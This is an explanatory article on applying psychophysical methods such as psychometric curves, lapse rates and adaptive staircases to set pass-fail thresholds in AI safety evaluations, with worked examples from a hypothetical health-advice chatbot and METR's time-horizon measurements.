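# Setting pass-fail thresholds for AI safety evaluations with psychophysical methods

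## Turning a score into a verdict

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does harmful things or is able to do them. Testers give the model a set of requests or tasks, a person or a program grades the responses, and the grades add up to a score. The developer usually uses the score to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release the model or switch on a safeguard. Someone therefore has to choose a cut-off, the score at which the verdict changes from pass to fail.

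Psychologists have worked on a related problem since the nineteenth century, in a field called psychophysics. Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan's *Psychophysics* (2023) describes the field as the set of methods for measuring sensation and perception through behaviour. People don't start seeing a light at one exact brightness, but psychophysicists have found repeatable ways to measure the faintest visible light, and to work out how much of the result depends on the eye and how much on the person's willingness to say "I saw it". The same methods can locate the point at which people start to call a chatbot's answer unacceptable.

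### Graded results, binary decisions

Safety tests produce scores rather than a simple pass or fail partly because a model handles some requests well and others badly, so testers naturally summarize the results as a rate. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a safety report published with the model) used two rates, one for harmless responses to harmful requests and one for needless refusals of benign requests.

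Answers also vary in how harmful they are. The severity scale in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI mental-health advice, puts answers likely to lead to death or irreversible harm at level 1. Level 3 covers reversible or limited harm, and level 4 covers minor omissions that might waste some of the user's time. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers had a reasoning model grade the harm in answers as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on both how bad the content could be and how likely it was to do damage. They were testing a training method that rewards a model for helping as far as safety policy allows, whereas older methods taught it to refuse outright. Models trained the new way gave fewer high-harm answers to malicious prompts. When they did fail, their answers tended to contain less usable detail, an improvement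 that counting answers only as safe or unsafe would have missed.

Deciding whether to use or release a model requires a coarser result than a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains pages of percentages, but its most consequential finding was the binary judgment that the model met the company's description of "Critical" cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's rules for severe risks, Astra then needed safeguards even for use inside the company, and staff paused work that did not comply. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that must be completed before a model can be used internally. A developer can make the choice less all-or-nothing by releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did internally with a period of restricted access, but each stage still needs a rule for moving to the next.

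### One model, two verdicts

An invented example shows how much the cut-off matters. A developer is testing a chatbot that gives health advice. An automated judge, a second AI model used in place of human raters, scores the danger of each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely dangerous). A panel of twenty people reads a sample of the answers without seeing the scores, and each panellist labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable.

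Answers at the ends of the scale are easy to pass or fail. One that scores 8 recommends water and rest for a mild headache and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. One that scores 93 tells a person with type 1 diabetes to skip insulin while ill. Answers in the middle are harder. One that scores 58 responds to a user who asks about taking paracetamol for a cold. It gives the correct daily limit but does not mention that many cold remedies already contain the drug. Everything in the answer is true, but a reader could still take a double dose.

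Suppose the developer has two versions of the chatbot, A and B, and collects 1,000 answers from each:

| Danger score | Answers from A | Answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 640 | 700 |
| 30–49 | 210 | 220 |
| 50–69 | 110 | 20 |
| 70–100 | 40 | 60 |

An answer fails if it scores at or above the cut-off, and the developer will release a version only if no more than 5% of its answers fail. With the cut-off at 50, version A has 150 failures, or 15%, so the developer doesn't release it. Raising the cut-off to 70 reduces the failures to 40, or 4%, and the developer releases the same model unchanged.

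Changing the threshold also changes which version looks safer. At 50, B looks much safer, with 80 failures to A's 150, but at 70, A looks safer, with 40 failures to B's 60. This is because A produces many middling answers like the one about paracetamol, while B produces fewer of those and more that are plainly dangerous. The 5% allowance is a separate choice, and a developer could also reverse the verdict by changing it.

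Published evaluations run into the same difficulty. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants of the kind built into smart glasses understood why a request was harmful. An automated judge awarded up to five points for naming who would be hurt, how, and with what result. To choose a cut-off, the researchers had three people label each of 225 responses and looked for the score at which the judge agreed best with the majority. Agreement was best at 3 points, with a balanced accuracy of 0.894 (the average of the judge's accuracy on the responses that people passed and on those that they failed). With that cut-off, 62.7% of the responses counted as showing understanding, compared with 56.9% with a cut-off of 4. The human vote gave 66.2%, which was still 3.5 percentage points above the result from the best-matching cut-off.

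Moving the cutoff can also reverse a ranking of models. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. The responses were sorted into four classes: full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. When partial refusals counted as refusals, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour correctly 88.9% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8% and Llama to 79.7%. GPT-5.2 often declines one part of a request and offers something else, so the change reclassified many of its responses, whereas Llama more often refuses or complies in full.

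### The faintest visible light

In 1942, Hecht and colleagues ran the classic psychophysical experiment on this kind of boundary. They had people sit in the dark until their eyes adapted, then showed them small, brief flashes of varying energy and asked after each one whether they had seen it. The observers never saw the weakest flashes and nearly always saw the strongest. In between, the same person would see a flash on one trial and miss an equally strong one on the next.

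Hecht and colleagues therefore recorded how often each observer said yes at each energy, and reported the energy that the observer saw 60% of the time. For their four main observers, Pugh (2018), in *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, gives the results as 48 to 148 photons arriving at the surface of the eye. A number of this kind is a threshold: the level of a stimulus at which an observer gives a stated response a stated share of the time. The share is part of the definition. Had the experimenters asked for 90%, the same observers on the same night would have had higher thresholds. The usual convention is 50%, which Hexley and colleagues call an arbitrary choice by the experimenter. (The full relation between the strength of the stimulus and the share of yes answers is a curve, and the threshold is one point on it.)

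Part of the variation came from the light, because a flash of fixed nominal energy delivers a slightly different number of photons each time. Hecht and colleagues attributed the differences between people to how strong a sensation each person required before saying yes. Later experimenters manipulated that requirement directly and found that people could reliably detect flashes three or more times weaker than the 1942 average of about 90 photons. The 1942 observers had been cautious, apparently because they did not want to report flashes they had not seen. In a 2016 experiment by Tinsley and colleagues, which Pugh also describes, people chose which of two intervals contained the light. When a single photon reached the eye, they were right 51.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If there is a level of light that has no effect on people's answers, it is hard to find.

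Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest change a person notices is a roughly constant proportion of the starting level, or ΔI / I = k, where I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the just noticeable change and k depends on the sense involved. If someone can barely tell 100 grams from 102, they will need about 1,020 grams to notice a difference from 1,000. Gustav Fechner, who set out psychophysics as a discipline in 1860, extended this into a law that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each tenfold increase in the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. Weber's ratio may not hold for danger scores, but both results are a reason to doubt that ten points mean the same thing to a panel at the bottom of a 100-point scale as at the top.

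A more basic difference between photons and danger scores is that an experimenter can check the energy of a flash with an instrument independent of the observer, whereas a score of 58 from an automated judge is itself a judgment. If the judge is erratic, the scale underlying the panel's verdicts is erratic too.

### Who is the observer?

In the health-advice example, the panellists are the observers and the chatbot's answers are the stimuli. The experiment measures what the panellists count as a failure. The result therefore depends on the panel as much as on the chatbot, and a panel of pharmacists might well set a different threshold.

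Researchers can also treat the AI model as the observer, varying the requests to find where it starts to refuse or make mistakes. Hexley and colleagues explicitly allow that a computational algorithm can, in principle, be a psychophysical observer. In *Psychlab* (2018), Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues built a simulated laboratory where a game-playing AI agent took standard vision tests, such as reporting which way the gap in a ring faced as the ring shrank. The agent had worse acuity than people at the same screen resolution, which an average reward would not have revealed. Leibo and colleagues also point out that thresholds are practical because they are in units of the stimulus, so an engineer who needs an agent to read signs of a certain size can easily tell whether it is able to. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to models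 that take in both images and text, by asking them in plain language about controlled patterns. Some of the models gave quite different results when the wording of the question changed slightly.

In safety evaluations, the stimulus is usually a request and the response of interest is a refusal. Gondil assembled 300 requests in five levels, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. The refusal rate was 0.3% at level 3 ("borderline") and 57% at level 4 ("likely harmful"), so refusals start somewhere between the two. The 57% comes mostly from averaging requests that models nearly always refuse with requests that they nearly always answer. Each model refused at most one of the 300 requests between 40% and 60% of the time.

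More recent work applies formal psychophysical methods to models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) plots how often a model says yes against a score for the strength of the evidence, then measures the curve's slope and crossing point. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats unsafe requests as the signal to be detected and refusals as yes answers. As its title indicates, system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, change the model's general readiness to refuse more than its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. A refusal threshold therefore describes a model together with its system prompt, and changing the prompt can move the threshold.

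Confusing the two set-ups leads to bad inferences. If a model starts refusing at level 4, that isn't evidence that people would want it to start there. A panel's line at a danger score of 60 also doesn't show which questions the chatbot will decline. Automated judges make the set-ups easier to confuse, because a judge is a measuring instrument in one experiment and can be the observer in another. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a check in which the judge is the observer. The researchers told one model to write replies that would rate either 1 or 10 on each of 13 mental-health risks, then tested whether a judge built on a different model could tell the low-risk replies from the high-risk ones.

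### Three questions about the same line

Suppose nine of the twenty panellists call the paracetamol answer unacceptable. This raises three questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

The panel's votes are direct evidence of where people draw the line. Eleven of the twenty panellists would let the answer through, and with enough answers and panellists the developer could estimate the score at which opinion divides evenly. Han and colleagues answered this type of question when they picked the cut-off that agreed best with their annotators.

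A vote of eleven to nine does not determine where the pass-fail line should be. The developer might fail the answer anyway because some users have liver disease, or pass it because a stricter rule would also block a lot of useful advice. The right place for the line can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders to users it believes are under 18, although the text of an answer may be identical. The same limit on what measurement can decide applies to *Artificial mental phenomena* (Liang and Acuna, 2019), which used psychophysical methods to measure gender bias in language software. The procedure gave the direction and strength of a bias, but the paper left it to a human judge or some other outside check to decide whether the bias broke anti-discrimination law.

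Neither the judge nor the panel has observed whether crossing the line leads to harm, which here means someone taking a double dose and being injured. Even expert ratings are forecasts. The severity scale in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* concerns what could happen if the user follows the advice. Test scores are also a poor guide to how often trouble occurs in ordinary use, because testers choose hard cases. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its challenging prompts do not represent average traffic. If version A fails on 15% of test questions, the share of its users who come to harm could be far smaller. To find out, the developer would need to know what people did after reading the answers, and what similar people did without them.

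## The threshold as a point on a curve of judgments

The panel's eleven-to-nine vote covers only the paracetamol answer. To find where the panel's opinion shifts from acceptable to unacceptable, the developer has to collect votes on answers across the danger scale and fit a curve to them. Psychophysicists call this curve the psychometric function, which relates the level of a stimulus to the probability of a given response. In the health-advice example, the level is an answer's danger score and the response is the label "unacceptable".

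### The parts of the curve

Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, write the general form as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

Here x is the level of the stimulus and ψ(x) is the probability of the response. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter α sets its location (how far left or right it sits), and β sets its slope (how quickly it climbs). A stricter panel has a curve further to the left because the panel starts to object at lower scores.

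The other two parameters describe responses that have nothing to do with the stimulus. The guess rate, γ, is how often observers give the response when there is no stimulus, and it sets the floor of the curve. The lapse rate, λ, is how far the top of the curve falls short of 100%. Observers blink, lose concentration or press the wrong key, so they sometimes fail to report even a very bright light.

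Suppose the twenty panellists are careful, so that γ and λ are both zero, and that their votes follow a logistic curve, a common choice for F:

P(unacceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − 60)/8))

The danger score is s, the location is 60 and β is 8. In this version of the formula, a larger β makes the curve shallower. For the paracetamol answer, which scored 58, the formula gives 44%, close to the 45% who objected. It gives 0.2% for the headache answer, which scored 8, and 98% for the insulin answer, which scored 93.

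The floor depends on the task. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), the observer must pick one of two options, as in the single-photon experiment. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so γ is 0.5 and the curve runs from 50% to 100%. In a yes/no task like the panel's, researchers usually set γ to zero. *Fitting the psychometric function*, a paper on estimating these curves, cautions that researchers often don't check such defaults, and that a wrong one can bias the threshold.

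The task also affects what a percentage means. Wichmann and Hill define the threshold as the level where F reaches 0.5. In a 2AFC task, the observer answers correctly about 75% of the time at that level. A "50% threshold" from one laboratory and a "75% correct" threshold from another can therefore be the same point.

### Collecting the votes

The simplest way to measure the curve is the method of constant stimuli. The experimenter picks a set of levels in advance, presents each one many times and records how often the observer gives the response. The developer might choose scores of 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. An experimenter can show the same flash fifty times, but a panellist would recognise a repeated answer and repeat the earlier label, so the developer needs several different answers at each score. Ten answers at each of the seven scores, read by all twenty panellists, would give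 1,400 votes.

A computer then fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which means finding the location and slope that make the observed votes most probable.

The fitted curve is an estimate, and its precision varies along its length. If the true curve is the one above and the votes are independent, a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about ±1.3 points for the 50% point and ±2.2 for the 90% point with 1,400 votes. With 140 votes, the intervals would run from 56 to 64 for the 50% point and from about 70 to 85 for the 90% point. Wichmann and Hill concluded from simulations that, for some choices of stimulus levels, 120 trials are too few to estimate thresholds and slopes reliably.

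Psychophysicists often calculate such intervals with a bootstrap, the subject of Wichmann and Hill's companion paper. One version generates thousands of simulated sets of votes from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to each set and measures how much the thresholds vary. For the panel, a bootstrap that treated all 1,400 votes as independent would give intervals that are too narrow, because if the automated judge scores one answer badly, the error shifts all twenty votes on that answer away from the curve. The developer should resample whole answers, and also whole panellists, because some people are stricter than others.

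### Choosing the percentage

Once the developer has the curve, reading off a threshold takes one line of arithmetic:

| Share of votes for "unacceptable" | Danger score |
|---|---|
| 25% | 51 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 75% | 69 |
| 90% | 78 |

All four thresholds come from the same panel's votes. The developer has to choose a percentage on the measured curve, and collecting more votes will not settle that choice. The cut-off would be 51 for a developer who wants to fail any answer that at least a quarter of people find unacceptable, and 78 for one who wants to fail only answers that nearly everyone rejects.

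The earlier cut-offs of 50 and 70, which gave opposite verdicts on version A, correspond to 22% and 78% of votes on this curve. Two colleagues who argue over those cut-offs might agree entirely about how people judge the answers but disagree about how many objections it should take to fail an answer.

The votes give a more precise estimate of the 50% point than of the 90% point, which is a reason to report the 50% point. But that precision has no bearing on how cautious a health chatbot should be.

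### A few careless answers

Wichmann and Hill give an example of how leaving out the lapse rate, λ, can distort a fitted curve. An observer in a 2AFC experiment has completed all but the last of 300 trials, run in six blocks of 50. The observer has made no mistakes at the strongest stimulus level, and the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045. On the last trial, which is at that level, the observer blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. If λ is fixed at zero, this one error lowers the slope to 0.560.

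This happens because maximum likelihood picks the curve that makes the observed responses most probable. A curve that rises to 100% makes an error at the strongest level almost impossible, so a single error there greatly lowers that curve's likelihood. The fit can make the error more probable only by flattening the whole curve. When Wichmann and Hill allowed λ to vary between 0 and 0.06, the estimated slope was 1.062, almost the same as before the blink.

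The panel would have the same trouble. Suppose that on 6% of votes a panellist clicks at random, perhaps after skimming the answer. The share of "unacceptable" votes then cannot fall below 3% or rise above 97%. With 200 votes at each score, the typical counts would be:

| Danger score | "Unacceptable" votes, careful panel | "Unacceptable" votes, 6% random clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 7 |
| 40 | 15 | 20 |
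| 50 | 45 | 48 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 155 | 152 |
| 80 | 185 | 180 |
| 100 | 199 | 193 |

The two sets of votes look similar, but a logistic fit that ignores guesses and lapses gives a β of 7.9 for the careful panel and 10.0 for the careless one, which moves the 90% point from 77 to 82. A developer who used 82 as the cut-off would pass an answer scoring 80, which more than nine in ten careful readers would reject. The 50% point stays at 60 only because random clicks distort both ends of this curve equally. If the careless panellists always clicked "acceptable" when they hurried, the 50% point would move too.

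Collecting more votes makes this error more misleading. In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, fixing λ at zero when observers did lapse made the estimated slopes up to 30% too shallow. More trials hardly changed the error but narrowed the confidence intervals, so the true value often fell outside the 95% interval.

The remedy is to estimate the lapse rate along with the rest of the curve, within narrow limits. According to the documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, the data contain almost no information about lapses if there are few trials near the top of the curve. The developer should therefore include some very easy cases, like the answer about insulin, even though nobody doubts how a careful reader would label them. If a panellist makes many errors on these, the problem is the panellist, not the cases. Wichmann and Hill suggest that an observer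 whose true lapse rate is above 6% needs encouragement or replacement.

### Just noticeable differences and shallow curves

The slope shows how finely observers discriminate. The usual measure is the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change that observers detect at a stated rate. An experimenter might hand people a 100-gram weight and a slightly heavier one, ask which is heavier, and increase the difference until they are right 75% of the time. If that takes 2 grams, the JND is 2 grams. As with a threshold, the JND depends on the percentage chosen.

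Under Weber's law, the JND grows in proportion to the starting level. The constant k is called the Weber fraction, and for these weights it is 0.02. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the Weber fraction in small language models with questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. One version of Meta's Llama had a Weber fraction of about 0.20, which Cacioli describes as within the human range. A similar-sized model from Mistral did not show the pattern. Both models did no better than chance at comparing durations and distances, even though their internal representations of those quantities were spaced roughly logarithmically, as Weber's law suggests. Anyone who uses a model to judge danger should therefore test its comparisons directly, at several places on the scale.

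On the panel's curve, the share of "unacceptable" judgments rises from 50% to 75% over 8.8 points. This distance is calculated like a JND, but it isn't a JND for danger, because the panellists never compared two answers. They might easily notice that one answer is 3 points worse than another and still accept both.

A shallow curve is a poor basis for a cut-off. The following three panels all have a 50% point of 60:

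| | β = 2 | β = 8 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 75% "unacceptable" | 62 | 69 | 82 |
| Score at 90% "unacceptable" | 64 | 78 | 104 |
| "Unacceptable" votes at a score of 55 | 8% | 35% | 44% |
| "Unacceptable" votes at a score of 65 | 92% | 65% | 56% |

With the steepest curve, the choice of rejection percentage hardly matters, because any value from 50% to 90% puts the cut-off between 60 and 64. A cut-off of 60 also separates answers that nearly everyone accepts from answers that nearly everyone rejects. With the shallowest curve, the same cut-off passes an answer that 44% of people reject and fails one that 56% reject. The 90% point is at 104, beyond the end of the scale, so a developer who required 90% rejection could not fail any answer.

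A larger panel would measure a shallow curve more precisely but would not make it steeper. The curve could be shallow because each panellist is unsure, because the panellists disagree with one another, or because the danger score leaves out much of what they care about.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses the same construction with the model as the observer. The stimuli are tasks, mostly in software engineering, and the level of each is the time that a skilled person needs to complete it. For most tasks, METR times several professionals and averages their successful attempts. The model then tries each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. As METR (2026) explained in a March note on its statistical assumptions, it fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time, which is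 equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task and b sets the slope. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so the curve falls from left to right. The probability of success is one half at t = h, and METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b). The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, and models usually finish the same tasks several times faster.

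The newest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The best public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The time horizon depends heavily on the success percentage chosen. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR reported a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success. At 80% it was 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. If the same curve held at higher percentages, the horizon would be about 9 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. "GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks" and "GPT-5 can be relied on for half-minute tasks" could both be fair readings of one curve. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons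 of Frontier AI Models*, does not give a 99% figure. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. The page shows that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of percentage has affected the horizon's length much more than its growth rate.

Lapses also affect METR's estimates, because models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them and METR's standard curve has no lapse rate. In the March note, METR took the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, it lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve was steeper, as it was for Wichmann and Hill once they allowed for lapses. METR also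 tried a curve that tops out at 99.5%, which is equivalent to a lapse rate of 0.005.

The collection also had too few tasks near the boundary. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The interval is so wide because the collection contained few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the rest. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that collection.

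A horizon also depends on which tasks are in the collection. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Horizons on ordinary work may differ even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work with METR-style horizons projected for the same models. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections are not METR measurements, but METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

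The time scale also has errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

By using the logarithm, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with time. The assumption held up well over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, while going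 from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one, even though the two steps are the same size on METR's chart.

Another prominent measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, also uses a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Like METR's method, it draws on item-response theory, a family of techniques from educational testing in which the chance of success depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The index does not convert ability into human time or any other outside unit. Nguyen and Fithian observe that this lets it combine many different benchmarks but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

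### Does free text have a scale?

The method needs stimuli that can be ordered, a response that becomes steadily more likely along that order, and enough cases near the boundary. Flashes of light easily meet all three conditions. So do the pictures in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), where models that accept images compared patches of different contrast and circles of different sizes. These models give identical answers to identical images, so the researchers made many pictures at each level of difference in contrast or size, varying only the incidental details. One model's choices followed smooth psychometric curves. Its curve for the size task was well off-centre because the model was biased against choosing the lower circle as the larger one.

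Written answers may not even have a clear order from least to most dangerous. An answer can be dangerous because it is likely to cause a minor injury or because it has a tiny chance of causing a death. It can contain a false statement, or be accurate but leave out a warning. An automated judge can combine these factors into one score, but the panel may weigh them differently.

Suppose half of the answers contain false statements and half leave out warnings. The panel is stricter about false statements, with a 50% point of 45, compared with 75 for missing warnings. Both curves are steep, with a β of 4. If the developer pools the answers, the share of "unacceptable" votes is 39% at a score of 50, 50% at 60 and 61% at 70. The pooled votes resemble one shallow curve with a threshold of 60, even though at that score the panel rejects 98% of the false statements and 2% of the missing warnings,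 and is not evenly divided on either. The pooled threshold would also move if the chatbot started making more errors of one kind.

METR's data contain a milder case of this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore reflects differences between tasks more than uncertainty about any one of them. The time a task takes people still predicts success well across METR's software tasks, but it may not elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

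The developer can check for the problem by fitting a separate curve to each kind of error. If the curves are nearly the same, a single danger scale is a reasonable simplification. If they aren't, the developer could set a cut-off for each kind of error, or revise the judge's instructions until errors with equal scores get similar votes.

The second condition, a steadily rising response, can also fail. A judge that reacts to alarming vocabulary might give 75 to an answer that describes the symptoms of a paracetamol overdose in detail and includes advice to go to hospital at once, though the panel would accept that answer. With enough answers like it, the share of "unacceptable" votes would dip at high scores, and the same percentage could correspond to two or three scores. A logistic curve cannot show the dip because it can only rise. The developer should first plot the raw shares, or fit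 a curve that can also fall. METR included two methods of this kind, a rolling average and a local regression, among its alternatives for Opus 4.6.

Finding cases near the boundary depends mostly on how the developer samples answers. Only 20 of version B's 1,000 answers scored between 50 and 69, so a panel reading a random sample would see about one such answer in fifty. Gondil's refusal tests had a similar gap, with no requests graded between the two levels where refusals rose sharply. The developer can pick answers by score instead of at random, choose each new one based on the votes so far, or have a model write the missing cases. Answers written to fill the gap need the same checks as the others, because a model asked to make an answer "slightly more dangerous" may also make it longer, blunter or less polite, and the panel may be reacting to those changes.

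## Finding the threshold with a staircase

The developer of the health-advice chatbot can learn more from each vote by choosing each new answer based on the votes so far. Psychophysicists call this an adaptive procedure, and the best-known kind is the staircase. The developer shows a milder answer after each rejection and a more dangerous one after each acceptance. The scores soon start moving up and down around the boundary.

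### Where a vote is most useful

Curves with different thresholds can look almost the same in their tails, as Sadil explains in *Staircases for Thresholds*. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the panel's 50% point is 55 or 65, and the curve is as steep as before (a β of 8). The panel would reject an answer scoring 20 about 1.2% of the time if the threshold were 55 and 0.4% of the time if it were 65, so a hundred votes on such answers would hardly help. For an answer scoring 60, the rejection rates would be 65% and 35%, and a few dozen votes would usually be enough to tell which threshold is right.

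For a logistic curve, the information one vote gives about the 50% point is P(1 − P)/β², where P is the chance of an "unacceptable" vote. This is largest when P is one half, which here is at a score of 60. A vote on an answer scoring 40 or 80 gives 28% as much information as a vote at 60, and a vote at 20 or 100 gives less than 3%. The developer's 1,400 votes, spread over seven scores, therefore locate the 50% point about as precisely as 600 votes at exactly 60 would. Putting every vote at the threshold would require already knowing it, but a staircase with 5-point steps would reach the same precision with only about 700 votes.

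The best place for a vote depends on what the developer wants to estimate. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, worked this out for a curve with the shape of a cumulative normal distribution. Votes at the midpoint are best for estimating the midpoint but give no information about the slope. Votes 1.57 standard deviations to either side of the midpoint are best for estimating the slope. Votes one standard deviation to either side are a good compromise, giving about 70% of the maximum precision for both estimates. Levitt also warned that no statistical method can make up for badly placed observations.

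### From explosives to hearing tests

Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood described the up-and-down method in 1948 as a way to test explosives. An engineer drops a weight on a sample of powder. If the sample explodes, the engineer drops the weight from one step lower on the next sample, and if it doesn't, from one step higher. Each drop needs a new sample even when nothing explodes. The National Bureau of Standards' *Manual on Experimental Statistics for Ordnance Engineers*, drafted in 1959, explains that a failed drop may pack the powder more tightly, which would make a second drop on the same sample unfair. The engineer can therefore estimate how the minimum height needed for an explosion varies across samples, but can't find the exact height for any one sample.

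Toxicologists use the method to estimate a chemical's LD50, the dose that kills half the animals that receive it. The OECD's international testing guideline, *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), sets the first dose one step below the best estimate of the LD50, or at 175 mg per kg of body weight if there is no estimate. The laboratory doses one animal at a time, usually 48 hours apart. If an animal survives, the next one gets about 3.2 times the dose, and if it dies, the next dose is smaller by the same factor. Testing often ends four to six animals after the first reversal (a change from survival to death or the reverse), with a limit of fifteen animals in total. The estimate tends to be pulled towards the starting dose, which is one reason for starting low.

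The guideline has a shorter procedure for a laboratory that only needs to know whether the LD50 is above 2,000 mg/kg. The laboratory doses up to five animals at that level, and the chemical passes if the first animal survives and at least two of the next four do. A chemical with an LD50 of exactly 2,000 mg/kg would pass only about a third of the time, because the OECD deliberately designed the test to err towards failing borderline chemicals. An AI developer who has already fixed a cut-off could likewise need fewer votes by testing only whether the panel's threshold is above it.

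Audiologists use uneven steps in hearing tests. *Hughson-Westlake Procedure* (2019), from the test-equipment manufacturer Interacoustics, describes a tone that gets 5 decibels louder until the patient responds and then drops by 10. The threshold is the level at which the patient responds on two of three rising presentations, or three of five. Hearing results affect medical, legal and employment decisions, so *Guidelines for Manual Pure-Tone Threshold Audiometry*, from ASHA, the American professional body for audiologists, sets out a standard procedure to keep results from depending on who gives the test.

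### A staircase in twelve votes

The developer starts at a score of 80, where most panellists should object. The step is 10 points until the first reversal and 5 points after that. The run ends at the sixth reversal.

| Vote | Danger score | Panellist's label | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | unacceptable | |
| 2 | 70 | unacceptable | |
| 3 | 60 | acceptable | 1st |
| 4 | 65 | unacceptable | 2nd |
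| 5 | 60 | unacceptable | |
| 6 | 55 | acceptable | 3rd |
| 7 | 60 | acceptable | |
| 8 | 65 | acceptable | |
| 9 | 70 | unacceptable | 4th |
| 10 | 65 | unacceptable | |
| 11 | 60 | acceptable | 5th |
| 12 | 65 | unacceptable | 6th |

The developer ignores the first two reversals, which depend heavily on the starting score, and averages the other four: (55 + 70 + 60 + 65) / 4 = 62.5. The true threshold in this example is 60. An error of 2.5 points is normal, because even twelve votes at exactly 60 would give a 95% interval of about ±9 points. The developer would need many runs like this to get a usable cut-off.

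Levitt recommends continuing for at least six or eight reversals and using an even number, so that peaks and troughs balance. The first step should be too large rather than too small. Levitt calculates that a first step twice the ideal size reduces efficiency by 25%, while a step half the ideal size loses nearly all of it, because the staircase takes so many trials to reach the threshold.

### Aiming above 50%

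The staircase in the table settles at 50% because that is where a step up and a step down are equally likely. To aim for a higher percentage, the developer can make steps down harder to get. Suppose the score drops only after two "unacceptable" votes in a row, and rises after any "acceptable" vote. If p is the chance of an "unacceptable" vote at a given score, the chance of getting two in a row is p². The staircase therefore settles where p² = 0.5, which makes p 0.707. Levitt's paper gives a table of such rules, and the same reasoning applies to longer sequences:

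| "Unacceptable" votes in a row before the score drops | Balance point | Share at which the staircase settles | Score on the panel's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 0.5 | 50% | 60 |
| 2 | p² = 0.5 | 70.7% | 67 |
| 3 | p³ = 0.5 | 79.4% | 71 |
| 4 | p⁴ = 0.5 | 84.1% | 73 |

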